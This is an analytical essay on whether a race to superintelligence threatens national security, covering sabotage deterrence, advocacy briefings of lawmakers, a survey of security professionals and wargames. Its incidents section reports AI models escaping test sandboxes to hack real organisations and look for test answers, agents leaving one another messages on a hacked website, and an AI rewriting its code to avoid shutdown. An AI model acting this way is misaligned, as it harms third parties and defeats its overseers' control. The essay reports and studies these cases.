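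### Whether an attack would lead to war

A threat of sabotage loses credibility if the state building superintelligence can deter it. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review raised the possibility of answering a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

Suppose a rival's leaders rated domination at −100 and nuclear war at −1,000, and thought a cyberattack had a 50% chance of stopping the American project. Ignoring the risk of war, the attack would be worth 50 on average, so it would make sense only if that risk were below 5%. If they thought domination was as bad as nuclear war, they could accept a risk of up to 50%. Wildeford and Delaney's objection is therefore strong if the government is cautious but weak if it fears for its survival.

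The RAND analysts had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the same description fits an attempt to dominate the world, and argue that the builder is the aggressor. They expect attitudes to change as governments understand superintelligence better, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about who would be to blame, but whether sabotage leads to war depends on how the builder sees it. An American president who saw the project as defensive would probably regard sabotage as an attack on the United States.

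Covert sabotage seems safer because the victim may not know whom to blame. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller observes that a missile strike would be obvious, but a state could keep a cyberattack or an assassination secret, which makes retaliation harder to threaten.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that anonymous sabotage can still deter, but they also want early sabotage to warn the builder that it has crossed a line. The builder would miss that warning if the sabotage looked like an accident, and it could retaliate against the wrong country if it misidentified the saboteur. Delaney thinks Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since Russia has less hope of competing. China could therefore face retaliation for Russian sabotage.

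### Secrecy, dispersal and the dash to finish

A government that expected sabotage could spread its computing across many sites, put some of it underground and mislead foreign spies. Arnold expects both sides to understate their progress, and thinks AI could make such disinformation especially effective. Each side might also decide to strike first because it thought its rival was about to attack. Rehman and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

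Hendrycks and Khoja, who want states to leave their projects exposed, respond that fortifying a project would show rivals that its builder intended to continue. They also warn that a country with weak AI of its own, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the related concern that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

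These are good reasons to fear a world of fortified data centres, but they may not persuade any one government to leave its own unprotected. Companies also have ordinary reasons to improve their security, such as keeping criminals from stealing their models. If rivals treat better security as evidence of hostile intentions, they will misread many sensible precautions.

MAIM could also make a project more dangerous once it is under way. The threat may discourage a state from starting an intelligence recursion, but a state that has started one will want to finish before anyone can stop it. Mazarr notes that a state which reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could probably prevent the attack. Every week spent testing the system's safety would give rivals another week to act, so the threat could lead the builder to test less and accept a greater risk of losing control.

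Mazarr thinks stability requires the opposite of MAIM, which would keep both sides constantly ready to strike first. He argues that peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to destroy the other's weapons in a first strike. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and he would disperse and harden American AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making American AI more resilient, partly to avoid disrupting the country's progress.

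Cold War history supports both sides of this argument. Protecting missiles made war less likely, but protecting cities against missiles threatened to make it more likely, so the superpowers limited their missile defences in 1972. If AI brings only gradual advantages, as Mazarr expects, a hardened data centre is like a protected missile. If AI could soon disarm a rival, hardening a data centre is more like building a missile defence, and Hendrycks and Khoja have the better case. Mazarr's strategy would protect the builder from its rivals without slowing its work on superintelligence, though the strategy does include research on controlling AI.

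### What models and exercises suggest

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest between the United States and China mathematically. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so they end up sabotaging each other. MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will make actual sabotage unnecessary, but in this version it does not.

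Root then adds repeated rounds of play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough, and finds that each makes the contest less stable. The result for repeated rounds is surprising because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish a cheat later. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's final version, which includes dangers both countries share, such as misuse and AI systems with the wrong goals. This somewhat supports telling officials about loss of control as well as sabotage.

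*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, considers what would push states towards such a war. They judge that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. MAIM relies mainly on the second kind of attack. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the country that is behind may have more to fear from sabotage than the leader does.

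Restraint was also weak in exercises with human players. Abecassis has watched the United States and China sabotage each other's AI projects in two tabletop games, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The attacks commonly slowed both sides, but he had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and players know that no real city is at risk.

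RAND is also running a larger series of exercises on how people would handle an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through an emergency. In the scenario Rich Girven outlines, China announces a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within 12 months, while an American company says it has already reached it. Participants must respond before they can be sure what either claim means. Models with fixed payoffs leave out this difficulty.

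### What an official would do with the argument

An official can accept every premise of MAIM and still choose between two opposite policies, both of which Delaney describes. A government that wanted MAIM to work would leave its own data centres exposed and plan attacks on a rival's AI. A government that preferred to race would harden its data centres, spread training across many sites and threaten severe retaliation against anyone who sabotaged them.

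MAIM gives an official who wants restraint a useful argument. Colleagues who distrust China and care little about AI safety may still accept that China would not let the United States win unopposed, and that mutual inspections would be better than years of mutual sabotage. But the argument works only if they also believe that the United States could not protect its project at an acceptable cost, and many of them would presumably want to try to protect it.

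The hostile parts of MAIM are the easiest to adopt. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI, and military cyber commands need little excuse to prepare attacks on its data centres. The United States can do both without China's consent. Leaving American data centres exposed would require persuading politicians and companies to accept a known weakness, and would make sense only if China did the same. A government is therefore likely to prepare to attack its rival's AI while protecting its own, which removes the mutual vulnerability that MAIM depends on.

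According to the AI research newsletter Import AI, people who brief officials face a dilemma. The newsletter interprets Burdette and Demelash's paper as showing that leaders who believe in powerful AI are more likely to attack a rival's project. But keeping leaders ignorant would not be safe either.

MAIM is therefore more likely to lead officials to harden data centres and prepare attacks than to restrain their own country's project. It could still support restraint if advisers presented sabotage as the danger that an agreement would avoid, and proposed a workable way to inspect both sides. Delaney recommends research on verification and on controlling AI whether or not a government wants MAIM. Officials could begin that research while still defending their data centres.

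## How is the argument put to officials?

Governments hear much of the case against racing to superintelligence from small advocacy groups and research firms, which mainly approach legislators. These organizations give similar warnings but ask for different things. Some want officials to support a ban on superintelligence. Others want the country to prepare to sabotage a rival's project, or to build a better-guarded project of its own.

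### Who briefs whom

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meeting British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 as a policy adviser at ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent superintelligence. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament, so its staff wrote to members they did not know until they got a reply, then briefed them for 45 minutes. About 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks, and their small offices rarely had anyone with time to study it. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". One parliamentarian was sure a company's board would stop any project that posed unacceptable risks.

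The briefers then asked each politician to support a statement. It cites the scientists and company heads who have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It adds that "superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security", and calls for binding British regulation of the most powerful systems. About one in three agreed.

*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, reports 140 first briefings by February 2026, all but 14 of them with parliamentarians in person. In the United States the audience is mostly staff. ControlAI reports briefing more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, breaks this down into 18 members, plus staff at more than 90 congressional offices. The writer belongs to Torchbearer Community, which works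 with ControlAI.

MIRI relies more on documents, including short memos for policymakers. The Center for AI Safety promoted "Superintelligence Strategy" through an op-ed, interviews and meetings in Washington, and its Action Fund called the paper's recommendations the "most implementable approach yet" to national security in the age of AI. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, an American firm that studies AI and national security, spent a year working out how the government could run such a project. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators and intelligence professionals, and spoke to dozens of congressional offices to learn which proposals politicians would consider.

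Politicians also arrange briefings themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a private, hour-long session for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. The speakers were to be the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Company heads also meet senators. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* that the chief executives of OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia were due to see Senator Mark Warner.

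Most of the legislators ControlAI meets do not run armies or AI programmes, and the people who run them hear far more from industry. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI, in British government disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025. The comparison exaggerates the gap in overall access, because companies concentrate on ministers and ControlAI on Parliament.

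### The danger to the official's own country

The table compares four of these efforts.

| Who | Danger to the official's country | Answer to "What about China?" | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | A race endangers every state, including the leader | Deter a Chinese bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it | Deterrence, controls on the spread of dangerous AI, and a stronger domestic industry |
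| ControlAI | Superintelligence is a threat whoever builds it | A ban must cover China as well | Binding regulation at first, now a global prohibition |
| MIRI | Everyone would probably die | Chinese leaders have called for global rules | An international agreement to halt development |
| Harris and Harris | China could steal or cripple American AI, or the United States could lose control of it | China is already competing | A secured national project that includes research on control |

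Of these four, only the Center for AI Safety makes the full self-endangerment argument. Katzke and Futerman also make it in their article for a policy audience. They remind American readers that the nuclear arms race brought the United States closer to destruction than ever before, and that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two.

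MIRI's September 2024 briefing paper (MIRI, 2024) opens with a broader warning of an imminent risk of human extinction. That risk threatens the builder's country along with every other, but it doesn't by itself give the builder a reason to stop before others do.

The British MPs whom ControlAI briefs mostly hear about a danger from someone else's project, because Britain is not one of the two main contenders to build superintelligence. Supporting restraint is easier for them, since Britain would not be giving up a lead. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of how an American official would respond to the same briefing.

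Another approach is to start from dangers that officials already recognise. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing book that the Federation of American Scientists produced with the Future of Life Institute, first acknowledges AI's benefits to government and the armed forces, then discusses cyberattacks, faked media and the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An official may find this more credible than an opening about extinction, but could easily finish it thinking mainly about hostile people who misuse AI.

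### The answer to "What about China?"

MIRI answers with a three-page memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which quotes Chinese leaders and scientists who have called for cooperation or warned about losing control of AI. Sanders gave a similar answer in April 2026, when he brought the Chinese scholars Xue Lan and Zeng Yi into a discussion with American researchers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*, all four panellists thought prominent warnings about extinction were not overstated. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was unmoved and wrote, according to the newsletter Pekingnology, that the real danger to AI safety was another country setting the global standard.

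Quotations can show that Chinese leaders talk about the danger, but not that China would keep an agreement. In a trust dilemma, an official needs confidence that it would. ControlAI has the same difficulty when it tells Congress that nobody, including China, should build superintelligence. The goal is clear, but an official will still want to know how inspectors would catch a violation.

Katzke and Futerman present diplomacy as a form of strength. They suggest that President Trump could force China to negotiate by taking a strong stand against any attempt to build superintelligence, at home or abroad. They propose talks between officials and technical experts, followed by verification through energy monitoring, independent audits and controls built into chips. American officials could follow this plan without relying only on trust in Beijing, but the United States would have to oppose its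 own project before knowing what China will do.

Harris and Harris start from the opposite view of China. They describe Chinese companies as serious contenders and say Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. They also argue that China's plans for AI infrastructure, worth about $250 billion after adjusting for prices, could be the first step in a national superintelligence strategy. But a country would also build data centres to run ordinary AI services, so this spending is weak evidence of a race to superintelligence. The evidence of spying is more directly relevant, and is a reason to improve security whether or not China is racing.

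### Why the same warning leads to different requests

The requests also depend on judgements about whether engineers can learn to control superintelligence in time and whether China can be persuaded or forced to stop. MIRI's *Summary* of its proposed international agreement says that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. On that view, it hardly matters who builds it first, and the agreement would halt development, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to proceed safely.

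The Center for AI Safety also sees a serious danger of losing control, but it does not expect governments to give up a source of power voluntarily. The post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* says that voluntary pauses by companies cannot end the competition between states, so the Center asks for deterrence. The Action Fund told policymakers that its strategy would "ensure U.S. leadership", which would reassure an official who wants to race.

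Harris and Harris come closest to accepting the danger and recommending a race anyway. They asked 12 current and former researchers at leading AI companies about the chance of losing control of superintelligence, and typical answers ranged from 10% to 80%. Harris and Harris add that a superintelligence with goals different from ours probably could not be contained for long. Yet they are optimistic that it can be controlled, and write that "we can't afford to let fear of failure hold us back" in a race with China.

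Harris and Harris want the project itself to manage the risk of losing control. Leaders responsible for strategy, security and control would jointly approve the riskiest training runs. A specialist in control would report directly to the project's leadership, and researchers who disagreed with their bosses about the danger would have legal protection. The government would pay for control research, since companies have little commercial reason to do enough of it. These safeguards would be useful in any large AI project, but Harris and Harris also want to balance caution against an "imperative for speed", and to disrupt similar projects abroad, which could provoke the attacks that Katzke and Futerman fear.

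Katzke and Futerman's example assumes that holding back carries a 20% chance of a Chinese superintelligence. On that assumption, building would be safer than holding back at the lowest typical estimate Harris and Harris heard, but four times as dangerous at the highest. Harris and Harris believe the race has already begun, so they presumably think the chance is much higher than 20%, and their recommendation depends heavily on that belief.

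ControlAI's original statement asked only for binding regulation, but García Martínez says that later conversations moved on to prohibition as the campaign grew. Politicians who signed the statement therefore do not necessarily support a ban. A later bill, as described by Bernie Sanders's Senate office, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was ready.

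### From expert warnings to real incidents

Briefers used to rely mainly on the authority of experts. García Martínez found that saying "AI poses an extinction risk" invited the reply "How so?", which was hard for a campaigner to answer convincingly. Showing the list of people who signed the 2023 warning worked better, and some politicians remarked on seeing Bill Gates's name. Others suspected that company heads were exaggerating to attract investors. ControlAI replied that Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

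Briefers used laboratory tests as more concrete evidence. ControlAI used a study by Apollo Research, an AI safety group, in which models schemed against their developers. A leaflet for lawmakers, *AI Safety Briefing*, described an AI on a physical robot that changed its own code to stop a person from switching it off. Harris and Harris reported that OpenAI's o1-preview had broken out of one part of a faulty test to finish its task. All these examples came from tests, so a sceptical official could reply that nothing of the kind had happened to a real organisation.

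That reply became much harder to make in July 2026. In *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, Fatimah (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment with restricted internet access. The models found a way onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), they were looking for answers to help them pass the test. OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion the week before OpenAI identified its models as the source, and had already suspected a leading AI company.

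Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, with the earliest case dating from April. Two of the organisations had not noticed, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). In September, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) described another OpenAI case, in which a group of the company's agents had hacked a German website in May and used it to leave messages for one another.

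The OpenAI case is a real example of a system doing harm without hostility, and of a developer failing to contain it. The Anthropic cases are more ambiguous. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that someone had set up the test wrongly, and that the models were instructed to break into what they were told was a fictional network. Human error therefore explains much of what happened, but not all of it, because the three models did not all behave alike once they saw signs that the targets were real.

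These incidents are closer to the accidents that Danzig warned about in 2018 than to losing control of a superintelligence, with the important difference that the software found its own way to cause harm. The companies could still investigate what their systems had done and change how they tested them, and the victims were organisations rather than states. A system that cheats on a test also does not necessarily seek power. But the incidents suggest how a loss of control could start an international crisis. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might not believe that they had acted without orders.

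Briefers quickly began citing the incidents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that about a thousand agents had attacked Hugging Face. He predicted that companies that automated AI research would have groups of agents hundreds of times larger, supervised by people who relied on AI to explain what was happening (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). The incident alone cannot confirm this forecast. Kokotajlo also described a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, which officials could try to stop by regulating American companies, without first working out what China would do.

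The incidents raise the question of whether people could simply switch the agents off. A later memo from MIRI argues that agents will probably soon be able to keep themselves running outside human control. This is the claim officials most need to judge, and the 2026 cases provide little direct evidence about it.

### What is known about which message works

ControlAI's polling with YouGov found that 79% of the British public supported creating an AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. The polls measured public support for policies, so they don't show whether security is a more persuasive argument than extinction, either to the public or to officials.

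Staffers and MPs had told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but García Martínez reports that more than 100 parliamentarians did. The signatures also don't show whether a statement about national security alone would have won more support or less, because everyone saw one that combined extinction, national security and the economic benefits of specialised AI.

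A proper test would randomly assign officials to receive different messages. If one message persuaded a third of them and another persuaded half, researchers would need about 135 officials for each message to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. García Martínez's 140 first briefings, which took about 17 months, would have filled only one of the two groups.

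By May 2026 ControlAI had 125 signatories, and lgonza reports that 48.5% of politicians who had not already backed the campaign did so after a meeting. At that rate the roughly 160 meetings would have produced about 78 signatures, so dozens of people probably signed by email or before a briefing began. Some later supporters may also have trusted their colleagues more than the argument. García Martínez says that once 40 or 50 parliamentarians had signed, supporters began to recruit their colleagues. In Canada, Germany and the United States, ControlAI began by telling politicians that dozens of British lawmakers already recognised the threat.

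Torchbearer's assessment ranks ControlAI's campaign among the fastest in recent British politics. Torchbearer discloses that some ControlAI staff are its members and that ControlAI commented on a draft. One of the assessment's comparisons is with Zero Hour, a climate campaign that won the support of 246 members of the Westminster Parliament in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI's 125 signatories include 32 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Without them, it gained about 70 a year. That is still impressive for roughly three full-time advisers, but Zero Hour asked politicians to back a particular bill, a more specific commitment than ControlAI's statement.

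Outside reporting confirms that the campaign has a following. Fortune (2026) reported more than 125 supporters in July and said that the former MP Luciana Berger was leading the effort from the House of Lords. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reported that the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill that ControlAI drafted, although bills of this type very rarely become law. Other signs of influence are less independent. ControlAI credits its own work with prompting hearings in the Canadian Parliament, and Andrea's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* lists witnesses from ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. A legislator who heard all three might take their testimony as separate confirmation of the danger, although the groups already shared much of the same view.

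Legislators raise a more mixed set of concerns among themselves. At a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026, one member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots and another about AI-generated pornography, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office. Representative John McGuire feared that an AI system might stop American forces from killing an enemy because it judged the action immoral. His worry is about control, but it could lead him to want more obedient weapons rather than a slower AI race.

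The July incidents make the briefers' influence in Washington even harder to isolate. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and called its conduct "reckless", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But a senator could read about the attack in the news without meeting an advocate. When Congress returned in mid-September, eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reported urgent warnings but little agreement on whether Washington should intervene at all.

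## Do American national security professionals believe the danger is real?

The best evidence of what people inside the security establishment think comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report that the median respondent saw a 33% chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years. That is a high figure from people with this background, but it does not show that they think racing to superintelligence would make the United States less safe.

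### Who took part

IST sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. It found people through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others. Sixteen respondents answered in an interview and the rest online. The survey had more than 70 questions, and IST offered $150 to everyone who finished it.

Of the 111 respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Of those, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department, 33% in the Executive Office of the President and 21% in the intelligence agencies. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who co-wrote the report, said at its launch that many respondents were still in government and that her institute had struggled to reach such people before (Mauro, 2026,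 *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

### How likely they think a loss of control is

IST's report does not include the questionnaire, so the table uses the report's descriptions of the questions. Each percentage is a share of the people who answered that question.

| What IST asked | Answers |
|---|---|
| The probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; 87% of respondents gave 10% or more |
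| The probability of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 40% gave 5% or more; 26% gave 10% or more |
| The probability of AI-driven extinction within 50 years | A majority gave less than 1% |
| How much catastrophic risk society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership | 35% set the limit below 1%; 26% set it at 5% or higher; 24% were too uncertain to say |

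The wording matters most for the 33%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, describes AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it". If an AI agent attacked a company's servers for a week before its developers stopped it, that would fit the report's description of the question but not the press release's. A temporary loss of control like this would call for a very different government response than a permanent one.

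The press release also misreports the median probability, 33%, as the share of respondents who expected this to happen. At least half of the respondents thought AI was more likely to stay under human control over the next ten years than to escape it, but Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, said at the launch that they were "very confident" it would escape in that time.

The answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75% and clusters towards both ends. Respondents also disagreed about whether reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI, with 39% confident that they would, another 5% very confident and 39% sceptical.

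In written comments, some professionals described a slow loss of control, in which officials forget what they have handed over to AI and lose the skills to take it back. Others complained that the government has no procedure for acting on a warning sign. A vocal minority said AGI and superintelligence are not useful ideas for policy, and several of them suspected companies of defining the terms to attract investment.

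Most respondents expected very capable AI within the period defence planners consider. Their median forecast was 2032 for AI that matches people in every field and 2038 for AI that far surpasses them, though 20 respondents thought AI would never reach the second level. Some experts now expect it much sooner. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that superintelligence might arrive as early as 2027. Respondents who came to share that view would presumably raise their estimates of the chance of losing control within ten years.

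### The 61% who think the risk is too high

IST's most quoted result is that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. This figure covers only the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions behind it, so it leaves out anyone too unsure to name an acceptable level. About 25 of the 56 (45%) placed the risk in a higher range than their acceptable level, nine placed it in the same range and 22 placed it lower. The 61% is therefore about 34 people, fewer than a third of everyone who took part.

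IST sometimes claims more than its survey shows. Its report says at one point that most respondents think the risk already exceeds their limit, but only 45% of the 56 respondents think so. Even if IST had chosen those 56 people at random, the 61% figure would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

As the report describes it, the question behind the figure covers any catastrophe that AI causes, including a pandemic that terrorists engineered with an obedient AI. So the figure also doesn't measure how many people fear uncontrolled AI, although Tkeshelashvili presented it that way at the launch.

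### Why misuse still ranks first

When IST asked respondents for the top three AI threats to American national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second with 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI systems tied for third at 39%. Of these leading answers, ceding agency is the closest to loss of control.

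An official can consistently rank misuse above loss of control even while giving the latter a 33% chance. Suppose the official thinks that only one such loss of control in 20 would kill millions of people, which makes a 1.7% chance of mass death. If the same official sees a 3% chance that terrorists will use AI to kill as many, misuse is the bigger threat. Many respondents seem to reason similarly. Although 87% gave loss of control at least a 10% chance within ten years, only 26% gave a catastrophe a chance that high by 2050. Most of them must therefore think that AI could escape control without killing millions.

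Misuse also seems closer than loss of control. Among the chemical and biological weapons experts who answered a separate set of questions, a third said AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk of bioweapons. The two dangers overlap. Cybersecurity Dive highlighted respondents' warning that basic cybersecurity failures could lead to a loss of control.

Respondents gave a different answer about the armed forces. When asked about bringing AI into the military, 62% put the danger that it would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can handle among their top three concerns, more than chose any other. This could happen without an enemy misusing AI or the AI having aims of its own. A military could create this danger for itself by trying to be faster than its rival, so many respondents already accept a modest version of the idea that competition can be self-defeating.

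### Speed, safety and agreements

Respondents leaned only slightly towards caution. Asked to choose between developing AI quickly and developing it safely, 38% wanted a balance, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. Only 12% strongly favoured safety and 2% strongly favoured speed.

They were much less keen on the kind of AI that a race to superintelligence would produce. Only 10% would give priority to systems that are both highly autonomous and general-purpose, compared with 28% for systems that are highly autonomous but not general-purpose and 28% for the reverse. This is probably the survey's best evidence that they are not enthusiastic about superintelligence, but the question did not mention what China might be building.

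Of the respondents, 61% wanted the United States to pursue agreements on AI-enabled weapons and 10% were opposed. Most of the 14 people who answered "other" gave conditional support, and some of them doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. These agreements would not necessarily restrict superintelligence. One on autonomous drones, for example, would leave both countries free to race to build it. When respondents rated ways of preventing an AI catastrophe, international coordination came last, with 44% confident in it, compared with about three-quarters for testing.

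The benefits they hoped AI would bring partly explain why few wanted to stop. More than half named better health or medicine as its greatest promise, and about 30 people expected much faster scientific discovery. Others hoped for material abundance or personal tutoring for every child.

A majority of respondents (54%) expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7% expected it to reduce that risk. This is close to the claim that a race could provoke a rival. However, some respondents said the effect would depend on which country was ahead, and they could conclude that a longer American lead would be safer.

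### How far to trust the sample

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that their sample does not represent the national security community and probably contains too many people who think AI is important. Some 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy at some level. Two-thirds of the people IST invited did not complete the survey, and those who did may have been more worried. In the most extreme case, where all 239 people who did not finish thought the chance of losing control was below 10%, the share giving 10% or more would fall from 87% to about 28%.

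In a foreword, retired Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, say the sample's size was meant to guard against bias. But even a thousand people recruited through the same networks would have the same bias.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence, was the Institute for Security and Technology's (IST) partner from the start and paid for much of the work. *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) already listed a catastrophic loss of control among the subjects to study. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and it published results a campaigner might not welcome, including the low estimates of extinction risk. A sponsor's interests are more likely to affect the choice of survey questions than the answers.

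The results might be more alarming if IST collected answers now. It stopped on 15 July, just before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili said she was sure the incidents would have influenced the results.

### Whether they think racing harms American security

None of IST's published results answers this question. The closest result comes from a question about how much risk to accept for the benefits of AI leadership, but a person can find the risk unacceptable and still want to race. Suppose a respondent sees a 10% chance of catastrophe if America leads and a 15% chance if China does, and thinks society should accept no more than 5%. IST would count that person in the 61%, yet racing would still look safer to them.

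IST's survey does not show whether respondents would favour restraint, because it did not ask how losing control compares with losing to China, or whether they thought China would stop if America did. IST reports only that some respondents stressed winning the competition in their written answers, while others wanted to move resources into arms control even if that meant less capability. It does not say how many took each side.

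A few security professionals have addressed the question under their own names. Frelinger and Mueller, the RAND strategists who want to make American AI more resilient, write that an all-out race to AGI "poses serious national security risks for the United States". They blame the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Shanahan and Reiner advise AI companies to invest in testing instead of "the capability race everyone is already running", because faster releases would mean finding out too late who was right about the risk of losing control. All four criticize racing, but none calls for a halt.

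Others have described the danger without saying what it implies for the race. Steven Kelly, a former senior director for cybersecurity and emerging technology on the National Security Council staff, helped write the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026). A RAND witness told lawmakers in March 2025 that an AGI might "break out of the box", act with "agency beyond human control" and resist being turned off, according to The Washington Times (2025).

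Chris Brose, president of Anduril, a defence company that sells AI-driven weapons, disagrees with the critics of racing. He wants as much care as possible but says "we cannot slow down" (quoted by Thiessen, 2026, in *The AI danger that matters most?*). He argues that AI will improve itself, so a country that falls behind may never catch up. Katzke and Futerman start from the same premise but conclude that such rapid improvement makes a system hard to control. Brose does not explain how the leading country would stay in control.

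Politicians responsible for foreign and defence policy also tend to speak about China. Quaggin (2026), in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, reports that Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks were worried about China eroding the American lead. Similarly, the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, as summarised in BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, calls China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and stresses the need to stay ahead.

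The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI's goals do not quite match its makers' intentions. Whoever wrote the strategy's sentence knew about this danger and judged it smaller than the danger of moving too slowly. But official documents have to follow the administration's policy, so they are weak evidence of what their drafters privately believe.

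### What people do when they play it out

Exercises force players to choose. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, whose organisers found that races were destabilising. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) adds that players can still come to prioritise safety if they see it as part of national security. That is encouraging for people who make the security argument, but it rests on the organisers' impressions, not a controlled comparison.

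*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that ran four times from spring 2025 with 50 people, 17 of them current or former government officials. Participants played the president's senior security advisers and first had to respond to a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Those who suspected China said the attack would be an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. Those who suspected a rogue AI wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both. A week later in the game, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

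Because a loss of control was a premise of the scenario, the players' support for cooperation shows what they would do after one but not how likely they thought it was. The exercise does suggest that a government could mistake a rogue AI for a foreign attack.

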